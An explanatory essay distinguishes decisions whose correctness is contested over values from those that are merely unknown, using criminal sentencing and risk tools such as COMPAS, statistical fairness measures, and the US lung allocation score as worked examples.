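# Decisions whose correctness is contested rather than unknown

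## What separates a contested decision from an unknown one?

A decision can be hard to check because nobody yet knows how things will turn out, or because people disagree about what would make it right and would still disagree whatever the outcome. A judge sentencing a man for burglary faces the first difficulty in predicting whether the man will commit another crime within two years, and the second in deciding how long to imprison him.

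Anyone can check the judge's answer to the question about reoffending if they wait. If she predicts that the man will stay out of trouble, and he does so for two years, she was right. Waiting is only informative if he is free, because a man in a cell has little chance to burgle anyone. Nobody sees every crime, so researchers often use rearrest as a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing they care about. Both problems make the answer harder to observe, but there is still a fact about whether he broke into another house.

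People can disagree about how long the burglar's sentence should be even when they know all its effects. Suppose the judge gives him four years, and a decade later everybody knows what he did after his release, how his children fared, whether the sentence deterred other burglars in the town, and what would have happened had he served two years or six. One person may still think four years was too harsh, because a punishment should fit the wrong done and this was a small burglary. Another may think it was too short, because a longer term would have prevented the crime he committed in year five. They disagree about what prison is for and how much each purpose counts.

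An *unknown decision* is one whose correctness the facts would settle, but those facts are hidden, arrive late or are never observed. A *contested decision* is one whose correctness people would still dispute if they knew all the relevant facts, because they disagree about the values that define it. *Ground truth* is the answer against which someone scores a decision. It can come from a later event, such as a new burglary, or from a verdict, such as the sentence that three senior judges would have passed. The term sounds solid, which suits an event better than a verdict. *Verification* means checking a decision against a standard that the decider does not control, so a judge who reconsiders her sentence and finds it fair has not verified it. When the standard is a verdict, the *authority* is the person, group, text or procedure that supplies it.

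Under the *full-information test*, a decision is contested rather than unknown if the people involved would still disagree when they knew every fact and every outcome, including what would have come of the options nobody took. The test includes those options because most decisions close off the evidence about their alternatives, and people could mistake that missing evidence for a clash of values. Because the test is a thought experiment, its result is always somebody's estimate of how an argument would go, and people on both sides of a dispute tend to assume that their opponents would agree with them if they knew the facts.

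### Four cases

A bank has to decide whether to lend to a shopkeeper. If it lends, it will learn in five years whether he repays. If it refuses, it will never learn, but there is still a fact about what he would have done, and anyone who knew it could say whether the refusal was a mistake. The right decision is therefore unknown, provided everyone agrees that the bank should lend to people who will repay. If someone objects that the bank ought to take more risks in a poor district, the decision is also contested.

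Fierce or lasting disagreement among experts is poor evidence that a question is contested. Suppose two doctors disagree about a patient with chest pain, and one suspects a blocked artery while the other suspects a strained muscle. They may argue for weeks, and the patient may go home before anyone finds out who is right. The diagnosis is still unknown rather than contested, because a good enough look at the artery would settle the argument.

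The burglar's sentence is contested, although full information would narrow the dispute. Someone who wanted six years purely to deter other burglars would have to change their mind on learning that it deterred nobody, but someone who wanted six years because the man deserved them would not.

The test is clearest for the waiting list, because we can stipulate the facts. Two patients need a liver, and only one liver will arrive this year. Ann will die within the month without it and would gain five years of life with it. Ben can survive for most of the year without it and would gain twenty. Suppose the surgeons have these figures exactly right. They might rank the patients by years gained, with a bonus of *w* years for anyone in immediate danger. Ann then scores 5 + *w* and Ben scores 20, so Ann comes first if *w* is more than 15 and Ben if it is less. The number *w* is a *value weight*, which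 sets how much one goal (rescuing whoever is closest to death) counts against another (adding the most years of life). In practice, better forecasts could make the estimates of years gained more accurate, but no record of past transplants could determine what *w* should be.

Most real decisions, such as sentencing and organ allocation, have both contested and unknown parts, so it is usually more useful to apply the test to each part than to the whole decision.

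### Where the distinction comes from

In 1959 the sociologist James D. Thompson and Arthur Tuden drew a similar distinction among organisations' decisions. They classified decisions by whether the people deciding agree about what each option would lead to (causes) and about which results they want (goals). This gives a grid of four cells, each with its own way of deciding.

| | People agree on goals | People disagree on goals |
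|---|---|---|
| **People agree on causes** | Computation | Compromise |
| **People disagree on causes** | Judgment | Inspiration |

The MDWiki encyclopedia entry *James D. Thompson* explains these labels. Computation suits decisions, often short-term ones, where the information is fairly unambiguous. Judgment is the best educated guess of experienced people. Coalitions reach compromise by negotiating. People rely on inspiration when they have neither causes nor goals to guide them.

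Full information would move the decisions in the bottom row of this grid into the top row. Judgment would become computation, because people who wanted the same thing would now know which option delivers it, and inspiration would become compromise. No decision would move from the right-hand column, which holds the contested decisions, to the left. An organisation that mistakes a contested decision for a matter of judgment will look for a better expert when it needs to negotiate.

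Thompson and Tuden sorted decisions by what people agree on rather than by what is true, so their categories don't perfectly match the distinction between contested and unknown decisions. If all the members of a committee believe the same false theory about deterrence, their decision belongs in the computation cell, even though its correctness is still unknown.

*Essentially Contested Concepts*, by the philosopher W. B. Gallie (1956), contrasts two disputes about a picture. If someone claims that the picture is painted in oils and a critic replies that it is tempera, both know what would show who is right. If someone claims that it is a work of art, the critic may reject the use of the term. Gallie thought that no argument can end disputes over "art", "democracy", "social justice" or "a Christian life", though respectable arguments and evidence sustain them.

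He explained how this could happen with an invented sport, similar to skittles, that has no points or referees. The champions are the team that plays best. One team concentrates on speed, another on direction, and others on swerve or spin. Every bowler needs some of each, but supporters weigh these skills differently, and each group calls its own team the true champions. The supporters could agree on the speed and line of every ball and still disagree about which team is best.

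Gallie drew seven conditions from the example. An essentially contested concept expresses approval of some achievement. The achievement has several parts, people can rank those parts differently without absurdity, and changing circumstances may reshape it unpredictably. Each party also knows that others contest its use of the word, and has some grasp of their criteria. These five conditions define the concept, but a critic could still object that the supporters are only confused, and that they use "the champions" as one label for several different things, such as fast bowling and straight bowling. So Gallie added two conditions to separate a real contest from a confusion. All the parties must trace their use to a common exemplar, such as an admired early team or a long tradition of revolts against inequality, and it must be plausible that their rivalry helps keep the exemplar's achievement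 alive or develop it. He admitted that none of his real examples met all seven conditions precisely.

On his account, there are only two rival descriptions of social justice. In one, justice means arrangements that give deserving individuals their due. In the other, people cooperate to produce the necessities of a worthwhile life and share them so that everyone who cooperates can have such a life. Many disputes over public policy are still between these two views.

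Near the end of the essay, Gallie came very close to the full-information test. He wrote that moralists commonly claim that no two rational people with exactly the same factual knowledge of a situation will disagree about what is morally good in it. He accepted this for a few outstanding cases, such as acts of self-sacrifice, but doubted it for most others. For example, one person says that a dead man was a good husband. Another agrees that he was faithful, sober and hard-working and never raised his hand or his voice, and then adds a "but". The example is persuasive but not conclusive, because the "but" might introduce another fact, such as that he hardly spoke to his wife, which would bring the two speakers to agree. Their judgment is contested only if they still differ when both know every such fact.

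Not every contested decision involves one of Gallie's contested concepts. Two judges can mean the same thing by "deterrence" and "desert" and disagree only about how to weigh them. A decision also doesn't have to stay contested forever, as his concepts do. It is contested if facts would not end the dispute, but people can change their minds in other ways. In Gallie's own example, a wavering supporter sees a rival team perform well, better understands what its style has to offer, and changes sides with good reason. Firmer supporters feel the force of the same performance but don't switch. So a contested question isn't necessarily a matter of taste, though whether it can also have a correct answer is a separate problem.

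*Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (Rittel and Webber, 1973) makes the argument about government. It contrasts the "tame" problems that science grew up around, such as solving an equation, working out the structure of a compound or finding checkmate in five moves, with "wicked" problems, such as where to put a freeway, how to adjust a tax rate and what to do about crime. A tame problem can be extremely hard, but everyone can tell when somebody has solved it. Solutions to wicked problems are good or bad, never true or false. Rittel and Webber argued this partly because a society of many groups has no undisputed public good and no objective definition of equity. They were also thinking of how professionals had won wide approval for paving streets and laying sewers, when most people agreed on what was wrong, but met protest once the public began to ask who gained and who lost.

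"Wicked" and "contested" mean different things, though writers could easily confuse them. Rittel and Webber counted both the weakness of forecasting theory and the plurality of aims among the obstacles to good planning. How much traffic a freeway will carry in twenty years is a very difficult question, but its answer is unknown rather than contested.

They also raised a difficulty for the full-information test. What a planner needs to know about poverty depends on what she already thinks the problem is, such as a weak economy, poor schooling, bad health, or something else, so there is no neutral list of "all the relevant facts". The test avoids part of this problem by supplying every fact, relevant or not, so that nobody has to choose among them in advance. People would still disagree about which facts mattered, and where that disagreement reflects their values, it is part of what is contested.

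### Vague instructions and private doubts

Suppose a hospital manager tells a booking clerk to put urgent patients first, and the clerk does not know whether "urgent" means the patients in most pain or those in most danger. How to follow the instruction is unknown rather than contested, because what the manager meant is a fact and the clerk can phone her to find out. The question can look like a dispute about values because two clerks might well book the same morning differently.

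Her reply will settle what the instruction requires, but the patients may still contest whether pain ought to come before danger. Sometimes an instruction has no single intended meaning, as when a committee has chosen a vague word because each member could read it in his own way. Asking that committee what it meant would restart the original dispute. Still, asking takes little effort, and Gallie thought it reasonable to press people in any long dispute on whether they were really talking about the same thing.

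A person can also be unsure of her own values. The judge sentencing the burglar, for example, may not know whether she thinks desert should outweigh the chance of reform. Philosophers call this uncertainty about what ought to be done *normative uncertainty*. It is distinct from disagreement, since all the judges on a court may share the same doubt, and two judges may disagree while each is certain. Further reflection may resolve one person's doubt, but two people may disagree just as much after reflecting as they did before.

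Summaries of Thompson and Tuden's grid often confuse contested decisions with unknown ones. MDWiki, for instance, describes the compromise cell as the one where preferences are "uncertain", and then recommends bargaining between groups. Bargaining makes sense if the groups want different things, but a judge who is only unsure of her own view has no one to bargain with.

### Handing decisions to an AI system

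People usually come to trust a forecaster by seeing whether her forecasts come true, and they can judge an AI system the same way when the correctness of a decision is unknown. For example, a system could estimate the chance of reoffending for ten thousand people on release, and researchers could count how many had reoffended two years later. If about three in ten of those given a 30 per cent chance had reoffended, and the other groups matched their estimates as well, people would have some reason to trust the system. This test is slow and works only for people who were free to reoffend, but the evidence accumulates.

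If the system recommends ten thousand prison terms, data on what happened to the defendants over the following years will be valuable for every part of the decision that depends on consequences. The data will not include the correct sentences unless somebody adds them, and those entries will be the verdicts of some authority, such as a panel of judges or a set of guidelines. A high score against them means that the system agrees with the authority. Another ten thousand cases would measure that agreement more precisely, but would not show whether the sentences were correct.

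Environmental managers have met a version of this problem in adaptive management, where they treat a policy for a river or a forest as an experiment and adjust it as results come in. In *Appraising Adaptive Management* (1999), Kai Lee concluded that managers should use this approach only after the disputing parties have agreed on which questions the experiment should answer, and that they had not been doing so. The same order would suit a court with an AI adviser. If the parties first agree that reoffending within two years matters, results can show how well the adviser predicts it. The parties will still have to settle by some other means how much weight to give it relative to what the offender deserves.

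## What would stay in dispute in sentencing if every outcome were known?

A judge who sends a burglar to prison for four years may have several purposes. One is *desert*, or retribution, which means that the punishment should match the wrong he did. Another is *deterrence*, since the sentence might frighten him or other people out of burgling houses. A third is *incapacitation*, which means keeping him away from houses while he is in prison. A fourth is *rehabilitation*, since he might give up drugs or learn a trade there and come out with less reason to steal.

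These purposes can call for different sentences. Suppose the burglar took a television from an empty house, is addicted to heroin, and will almost certainly steal again to pay for the drug. Desert might justify six months in prison, rehabilitation might justify a place at a clinic, and incapacitation might justify as many years in prison as the law permits.

Section 3553(a) of *Title 18* of the United States Code, which covers federal crimes, requires US federal judges to consider all four purposes: just punishment, deterrence, protection of the public from the defendant's further crimes, and any training or medical treatment he needs. Congress did not rank or weight them. Judges must also consider the range of months that the US Sentencing Commission recommends for similar offences and offenders, which would settle much of the weighing if it were binding. But the ranges have been only advisory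 since the Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Booker*, as Norton Tooby's *Criminal Defense of Immigrants* explains. Two conscientious judges can therefore weigh the purposes differently and both comply with the statute, which may account for some of the variation in sentences.

The statute requires a sentence to be "sufficient, but not greater than necessary" for the purposes it lists. Under *United States v. Pugh* (2019), a federal appeals ruling from the Second Circuit, a judge who finds a lower sentence just as effective as a higher one must choose the lower. This rule breaks ties but does not rank the purposes. If six years would protect the public better and four would be closer to what the burglar deserves, the judge must decide how much each purpose counts before she can tell whether the two sentences are equally effective.

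### Which parts could outcomes settle?

The judge's four years depend on her answers to a number of smaller questions, and the full-information test gives different results for them.

| Question behind the sentence | Would full information settle it? |
|---|---|
| Will he burgle again if he goes free? | Yes |
| Will prison make him more likely to burgle, or less? | Yes |
| How many burglaries by other people will the sentence deter? | Yes |
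| How much punishment does this burglary deserve? | No |
| May she lengthen the sentence because of crimes he has yet to commit? | No |
| How many prevented burglaries would justify another year in prison? | No |

The Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) notes the American Bar Association's warning that low-risk offenders may become more likely to reoffend when placed among higher-risk ones. Whether this will happen to the burglar is unknown rather than contested, though nobody can observe the same man's life both with prison and without it.

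Facts also bear on the last three questions. If the burglar knew that a child was asleep upstairs, most people would think he deserved more punishment. But suppose everyone knows that keeping a hundred burglars in prison for six years instead of four prevents exactly thirty burglaries. That is 200 extra years of imprisonment, or nearly seven years for each burglary prevented. One person may think the extra imprisonment is reasonable and another may find it outrageous, though neither has the facts wrong. Someone who cares only about desert will reject this way of deciding the sentence.

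### Rearrest as a stand-in for reoffending

Courts and prisons often answer the first question in the table with the help of a *risk assessment tool*, which uses facts about a person, such as his age and criminal record, to score how likely he is to offend again. This prediction should be among the easiest parts of a sentencing decision to check. But the philosopher Dasha Pruss points out in *Mechanical Jurisprudence and Domain Distortion* that the tools generally estimate the risk of rearrest. Rearrest depends on the police as well as on the offender.

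Two hypothetical neighbourhoods each have 1,000 people recently out of prison, and 400 in each commit another burglary. The police catch half of these burglars in the first neighbourhood, where they patrol heavily, and a quarter in the second, so the rearrest rates are 20 per cent and 10 per cent. A tool trained on these arrests would rate people in the first neighbourhood as twice as risky, although people in both reoffend equally often. Researchers who compared its scores with rearrests would find that they matched, and another ten years of arrest records would not reveal the mistake. This is still a problem of missing facts, and interviews with burglary victims in both neighbourhoods might well expose it.

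The designers of a tool also have to choose what to predict. According to *Assessing Risk*, an article about judges' use of these tools, the outcome may be any new crime, only a violent one, a failure to appear in court, or a technical breach of probation or parole. The designers could not learn from any outcome data which of these a court ought to care about. A judge who believed that prison was for violent people would have little use for a tool that predicted missed appointments with a parole officer, even if it did so very accurately.

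Even a plain count of what happened to people after release can be hard to interpret. In the Louisiana Board of Pardons and Parole's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), the chairman wrote that about 23 per cent of the people released by its parole committee returned to custody over five years, and took this as evidence that the board's approach works. The approach may well work, but the board chose whom to release, so some of its success could come from picking people who would have stayed out of trouble anyway. The figure also leaves out anyone the board kept in prison who would have done equally well outside.

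### The sentence of Eric Loomis

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, believed Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing him, the judge received a report that included his scores from COMPAS, a tool the company Northpointe had designed to help corrections staff place offenders and plan their supervision and treatment. COMPAS rates a person's risk of misconduct before trial, of reoffending in general, and of violent reoffending, each from one to ten. Loomis scored high on all three.

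The report warned that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone went to prison or how severe the sentence should be. The judge still cited them, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record on supervision, when he ruled out probation. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five under supervision.

Loomis appealed on three grounds. Northpointe treated its method as a trade secret, so he could not check how it had calculated his scores. The scores described groups of people like him rather than him individually. The tool also took his sex into account. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld the sentence, noting that the trial judge had given other reasons for it and had later said he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores.

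The court limited how judges could use COMPAS. It observed that sentencing has four commonly cited purposes, while COMPAS was built to address only treatment needs and the risk of reoffending, so using it to set the length of a sentence was "a poor fit". Judges may consider the scores when diverting low-risk offenders from prison, assessing whether someone can be supervised safely in the community, and setting the conditions of that supervision. They may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must give independent reasons for the sentence. Reports containing the scores must also carry written warnings, including that Northpointe keeps its method secret, that some studies have questioned whether such scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk, and that nobody had yet completed a validation study on Wisconsin offenders.

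This distinction may be hard to maintain in practice, because someone whom a judge considers unsafe to supervise in the community will usually go to prison. A score that influences the judgment about supervision therefore also influences the decision to imprison. The court answered that scores may inform the judge's decision but not determine it. The main evidence that they had not determined it in Loomis's case was the judge's own statement, which is not independent confirmation.

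The argument over sex is a good example of a contested question. Better statistics would not have helped either side much, because both appeared to agree that men reoffend more often than women on average. The State argued that a tool that ignored this would be inaccurate for both sexes. Loomis argued that even an accurate generalisation about men could be an improper basis for sentencing one man. The court thought that accuracy served defendants as well as institutions, and found no proof that the judge had relied on Loomis's sex.

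Pruss thinks that risk tools bring in a view about the purpose of punishment without anyone having to defend it. If a judge bases a sentence on features unrelated to past crimes, such as a person's social and economic background, she is treating punishment as a means of controlling crime rather than as retribution. This seems right when the score alone determines the sentence, but judges can also combine the two purposes. The psychologist Jennifer Skeem and the legal scholar John Monahan, whom the Wisconsin court quoted, wrote that risk should never lengthen a sentence beyond what a person morally deserves. On that view, a judge might decide that a burglar deserves between two and four years and use his risk to choose within that range. She would still have to defend the four-year maximum on grounds other than the risk score.

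### How courts and prisons use the scores now

An official may be free to ignore a score or required to follow it. RAND's *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice* (2026) criticizes how people often discuss and govern the many AI tools in American policing, courts and prisons as one kind of technology, although the tools differ widely in their influence on human judgment.

US states have made risk scores advisory at sentencing. According to *Judging Risk*, Virginia was the first to build them into its sentencing guidelines, and it used them to offer alternatives to prison to the lowest-risk drug and property offenders. Some judges hardly look at the scores. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a study of Pennsylvania, attributed judges' neglect of the state's tool to local customs about pre-sentence reports, changes the sentencing commission made after years of resistance, and poor communication with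 judges, rather than to a general distrust of algorithms.

Louisiana has gone much further with parole. ProPublica's *An algorithm deemed this nearly blind 70-year-old prisoner a ‘moderate risk.’* (2025) describes Calvin Alexander, who was more than halfway through a 20-year sentence for drug offences. He used a wheelchair, had a clean disciplinary record, and had taken anger management classes and learned a trade. Two months before his parole hearing, officials wrote that he was no longer eligible. A scoring system had rated him a moderate risk, and a new state law allowed hearings only for prisoners with a low-risk score. *Louisiana’s Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More* (Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara, May 2026) still described the parole board's power as largely ceded to an algorithm.

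Legislators decided that moderate risk was too much, but they could have drawn the line elsewhere without disputing any prediction. The state does not apply the line to everyone. ProPublica reported that the board did not have to require low-risk scores at hearings on parole for deportation. The board's director defended the exception, saying that such parole is fundamentally different from releasing someone who is ready to live in the community. The state has a different purpose in releasing a prisoner for deportation, even if his score would be the same in both cases.

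Michigan officials plan to begin testing software from the non-profit Recidiviz in several men's prisons in December 2026. The software would help assign prisoners to five security levels, which a committee of prison staff used to do. According to a Russian technology site's report, *Мичиган запускает ИИ-алгоритм для сортировки заключённых по уровню опасности* (2026), officials say the software will improve predictions of violence by about 30 per cent but have not disclosed the data behind this figure. Outside researchers could test the claim if officials released the data.

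Officials in England and Wales have used the Oasys tool since 2001, and its predictions help inform whether an offender gets a community, suspended or prison sentence. The Conversation's *A 'black box' AI system has been influencing criminal justice decisions* reported that for more than two decades the government did not let outside scientists examine the underlying data. In a review of the criminal courts, Sir Brian Leveson recommended AI for tasks such as summarising case files but warned that predictive tools had too much potential for bias and should not replace human judgment, according to Legal Cheek's *Use AI to help tackle huge court backlog, says top retired judge* (2026).

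### When two measures of fairness conflict

Suppose a tool flags some people as high risk, all of them go free anyway, and everyone later learns exactly who reoffended, rather than only who was rearrested. People could still disagree about whether the tool treated two groups fairly, because there are several ways to count its mistakes.

A group's *base rate*, *p*, is the share of its members who reoffended. The tool's *positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of flagged people who reoffended. Its *false negative rate* (FNR) is the share of reoffenders whom it did not flag, so it flagged the remaining 1 − FNR. Its *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders whom it flagged.

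These four numbers constrain one another. In a group of *N* people, *pN* reoffend, and the tool correctly flags *pN* × (1 − FNR) of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of people wrongly flagged, and dividing that by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who did not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

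If PPV and FNR are the same for two groups, the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate, unless the tool never flags anyone wrongly or detects no reoffenders. The example below uses two groups of 1,000 people. In each group, the tool detects 60 per cent of reoffenders, and 60 per cent of the people it flags reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 500 | 300 |
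| Flagged, and reoffended | 300 | 180 |
| Flagged, but did not reoffend | 200 | 120 |
| Did not reoffend (total) | 500 | 700 |
| Positive predictive value | 300/500 = 60% | 180/300 = 60% |
| False positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 120/700 = 17% |

Someone defending the tool can say that people it flags have a 60 per cent chance of reoffending, whichever group they belong to. A man in group A who did not reoffend can reply that the tool was more than twice as likely to flag him as it was to flag a man in group B who also did not reoffend.

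The designers could adjust the tool to give both groups a false positive rate of 17 per cent. If it still detected 60 per cent of the reoffenders in each group, its PPV in group A would have to rise to about 78 per cent, and people in group B could complain that it flagged them on weaker evidence. If the PPV stayed at 60 per cent, the tool could detect only about 26 per cent of the reoffenders in group A, and the future victims of those it missed might complain instead.

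This conflict would end if the tool knew everyone's future, because it would then make no mistakes. But even though the people grading the tool now know all 2,000 outcomes, they still have to decide how a tool without that knowledge should have distributed its errors.

COMPAS was the subject of such a dispute in 2016. According to *Μπορούν οι αλγόριθμοι να δικάζουν;*, a Greek opinion article in Dnews, the news organisation ProPublica studied more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled high risk. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were more often labelled low risk. Northpointe replied that the tool was not biased, because black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates. ProPublica answered, in Pruss's summary, that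 this was not enough for someone in the group more likely to be wrongly classified. Both sides' figures could be correct. In 2017 the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed that such conflicts are unavoidable for imperfect tools when the groups reoffend at different rates.

Some of that dispute was about unknown facts. The base rates in Broward County came from police records, and if the police arrested black offenders more readily than white ones, the real difference in reoffending would have been smaller than the records suggested. If there had been no real difference, the two measures would not have had to conflict under the formula. If there was a real difference, the two sides would have had much the same argument even with better records.

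### Can argument settle which measure matters?

The philosopher Brian Hedden thinks it can, at least in part. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), he defends *calibration*, the requirement that each score correspond to the same rate of reoffending in every group. Calibration is close to Northpointe's reply, but it is stricter than equal PPV because it applies to low scores as well as high ones.

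Hedden imagines people in two rooms, each holding a coin marked with its true chance of landing heads. A predictor reads the mark on each coin and predicts heads if the chance is above one half. It uses the only relevant information and ignores which room anyone is in, so it is hard to see how it could be unfair.

Suppose that room A holds 75 people whose coins land heads 60 per cent of the time and 25 whose coins land heads 20 per cent of the time. Room B holds 25 of the first kind and 75 of the second. On average, 50 coins in room A and 30 in room B will land heads, the same base rates as before. The predictor is perfectly calibrated, but on average it will predict heads for 30 of the 50 coins that land tails in room A, a false positive rate of 60 per cent, and for only 10 of the 70 in room B, or 14 per cent. If the predictor is fair, a gap in false positive rates cannot by itself prove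 that a tool is unfair.

The example is persuasive on that point, and it shows that people can make progress on a contested question without learning new facts. But it does not show that a calibrated tool must be fair. A tool that gave every defendant their group's average reoffending rate, say 50 per cent for group A and 30 per cent for group B, would be perfectly calibrated while ignoring everything else about them. Defendants also aren't labelled with their true chance of reoffending, as the coins are. A court has to infer it from things like past arrests, which may themselves reflect unfair treatment. Someone could accept Hedden's verdict about the coins and still think a large gap in false positive rates is a good reason to investigate a tool.

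The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan takes roughly that position on error rates, but he has a more basic objection to the whole debate. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), he asks whether it would have been just to use COMPAS if ProPublica had found no racial disparity in it. Comparing groups can't show whether it would. In the worked example, the designers could equalise the false positive rates by raising group B's to 40 per cent, wrongly flagging 280 people in that group instead of 120. The groups would then be equal on that measure, but nobody in group A would be better off.

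Narayanan's main example is detention before trial, where the state may hold people because of what they might do. Critics call this "precrime" and argue that it fails to respect people as responsible agents, who can still decide not to commit the crime. He argues that this debate matters and that the focus on comparing groups has pushed it aside, but he does not claim that the critics are right. He mentions other objections unrelated to unequal error rates, such as that defendants struggle to understand or challenge a score.

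A convicted burglar is in a different position, since he has already done something that deserves punishment. But if he deserves four years and the judge gives him six because he is likely to reoffend, the critics' objection applies to the last two, and it would apply even if the prediction were certain. Suppose that a tool has never been wrong, and it predicts that he will break into a house in year five unless he is still in prison. It makes no false positives in any group, so no one can object that its mistakes fall unequally. One person may still think that the householder's safety justifies holding him, while another thinks that the state may not punish a man for a burglary he hasn't committed. In section 3553(a), Congress told federal judges to consider protecting the public from the defendant's further crimes, but not how many months that could add to his sentence.

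## What would stay in dispute in allocation and policy?

Congress left federal judges to decide how much weight to give each purpose of a criminal sentence. The officials who allocate donated lungs in the United States have written down the weight they give each factor, to four decimal places, so it is easier to see which parts of their decisions later events could prove wrong.

### How the US lung score works

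The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the national rules for allocating organs. Since March 2023 it has ranked lung patients by a *Composite Allocation Score*. When a donor's lungs become available, a computer lists the medically suitable patients in order of score, and the patient at the top gets the first offer. Under the old rules, the network first sorted patients into groups, largely by distance and blood type. Miller and Alcorn (2021), in *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, pointed out that a patient 251 nautical miles from the donor could lose out to a much less urgent patient 249 nautical miles away.

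Each patient now gets a rating between 0 and 1 on each of eight attributes. The computer multiplies each rating by a weight and adds up the results. The highest possible score is about 100. The current weights below took effect on 7 May 2026 and come from OPTN's *A Guide to Calculating the Lung Composite Allocation Score*. The earlier weights come from OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025).

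| Attribute | Weight before May 2026 | Weight now | What later data could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency (expected survival over the next year without a transplant) | 25 | 23.61 | Whether patients who are still waiting live as long as predicted |
| Benefit (expected survival over the five years after a transplant) | 25 | 23.61 | Whether recipients live as long as predicted |
| Blood type, antibodies and height that make a patient hard to match | 5 each | 4.72 each | Whether these patients wait longer or die more often |
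| Under 18 when joining the list | 20 | 18.89 | How much sooner children get lungs |
| Has donated an organ while alive | 5 | 4.72 | Whether past donors get lungs sooner |
| Closeness to the donor's hospital | 10 | 15 | Travel distances, costs and delays |

The benefit rating is the number of days the patient should live in the first five years after a transplant, divided by 1,826, the number of days in five years. The urgency rating follows a curve. If a statistical model expects someone to live *d* of the next 365 days without a transplant, the rating is

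(25^(1 − *d*/365) − 1)/24

A patient with 30 expected days of survival gets a rating of 0.76, and one with 180 gets 0.17. A linear scale would give them 0.92 and 0.51. OPTN chose the curve to magnify the differences between the patients closest to death, and it acknowledges in its guide that either data analysis or value judgments can determine the shape of a rating scale. So some of the score's value judgments are in the ratings rather than the weights.

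Researchers can check predictions of survival after a lung transplant by following recipients for five years. The score the network used before 2023 overestimated the risk of death after a transplant, and so underestimated how much the sickest patients stood to gain. Predictions of survival without a transplant are harder to check, because the most urgent patients tend to get lungs sooner, and researchers then can't observe how long those patients would have lived without them.

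Outcome data can also expose a mistake in the design of the rules. Patients with type O blood can accept lungs only from type O donors, about half of all donors, while other patients can accept type O lungs and some others. In a public comment on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, Neeraj Sinha recounts that transplant rates for type O patients fell soon after the new score was introduced, because it no longer favoured patients whose blood type was identical to the donor's. Simulations had underestimated the effect. The network gave type O patients more points that September, and their transplant rates improved.

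The score appears to have worked well in other ways. The trade magazine RT reported that the most urgent 5 per cent of patients were about a third as likely to die on the waiting list as such patients were under the pre-2017 rules. Almost everybody wants fewer of these deaths, but people can still disagree about how much long-term survival to give up to prevent them.

### Two patients and one weight

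Suppose two patients differ only in urgency and benefit. Patient A is close to death and would gain less from a transplant, with ratings of 1.0 for urgency and 0.4 for benefit. Patient B can wait longer and would gain more, with ratings of 0.3 and 1.0. If *w* is the share of the weight that goes to urgency, and the rest goes to benefit, their scores are

A: *w* × 1.0 + (1 − *w*) × 0.4 = 0.4 + 0.6*w*

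B: *w* × 0.3 + (1 − *w*) × 1.0 = 1 − 0.7*w*

Patient A comes first if urgency carries more than about 46 per cent of the weight (1.3*w* > 0.6). The network weights urgency and benefit equally, so A leads by 0.70 to 0.65. Before 2023 it weighted urgency twice as heavily as benefit, so A would have led by 0.80 to 0.53. If it weighted benefit twice as heavily as urgency, B would lead by 0.77 to 0.60.

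Better forecasts could change who gets the lungs. If doctors learned that A's benefit rating should have been 0.2, urgency would need more than 53 per cent of the weight for A to come first, so B would come first under equal weights. Perfect forecasts would give both patients the right ratings and therefore the exact threshold. As with Ann and Ben's liver, they would not settle which side of the threshold *w* should be on. A third patient who rated lower than B on both urgency and benefit would rank below B whatever *w* was.

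Researchers could simulate thousands of allocations to find the value of *w* that saves the most years of life. This would settle the choice of *w* if everyone agreed that saving the most years of life was the only aim, but many people would still give some priority to a patient in immediate danger.

This kind of experiment is more useful for setting the weight on distance, because nearly everyone cares about distance only for its effects, such as the cost of the flight and whether the delay damages the lungs or makes them harder to place. If people agreed on how much those effects mattered, researchers could work out roughly how many points distance should get.

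The network's lung committee tried several ways of finding weights, and Miller and Alcorn report that the results differed widely. One analysis found that the old rules for adult donors had in effect given 81 per cent of the weight to distance and 10 per cent to medical priority. The committee also invited patients, professionals and the public to compare the attributes two at a time. The 196 people who responded gave high priority to children, survival and patients who are hard to match. They generally gave efficiency lower priority, except for those who worked for organ recovery organisations. The analysis is good evidence of what the old rules did, and the survey is good evidence of what 196 volunteers preferred, but neither establishes who may set the weights.

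The committee had simulations of the likely results of each choice. Maryam Valapour and her colleagues compared six versions of the score with the old rules. According to a summary in Physician's Weekly, simulated deaths on the waiting list fell by 36 to 47 per cent, and they fell more when the score gave less weight to distance and more to urgency. When urgency and benefit had equal weight, more of the transplants went to patients with the best expected survival afterwards.

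### Five points for distance

In October 2025 the federal agency that oversees the network reported that organisations had increasingly been allocating lungs outside the official order since the new score took effect. The network's board responded by raising the weight on distance from 10 to 15 and cutting the other weights in proportion. The board hoped that shorter journeys and fewer hospitals near the top of each list would make the rules easier to follow.

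Distance from the donor could easily reverse the order of patients A and B. A now leads by about 2.4 points out of 100. Between 400 and 1,000 nautical miles from the donor, a patient loses 1.5 points for every extra 100 miles. If B's hospital is 400 miles away and A's is 600, A loses 3 more points than B, and B comes first.

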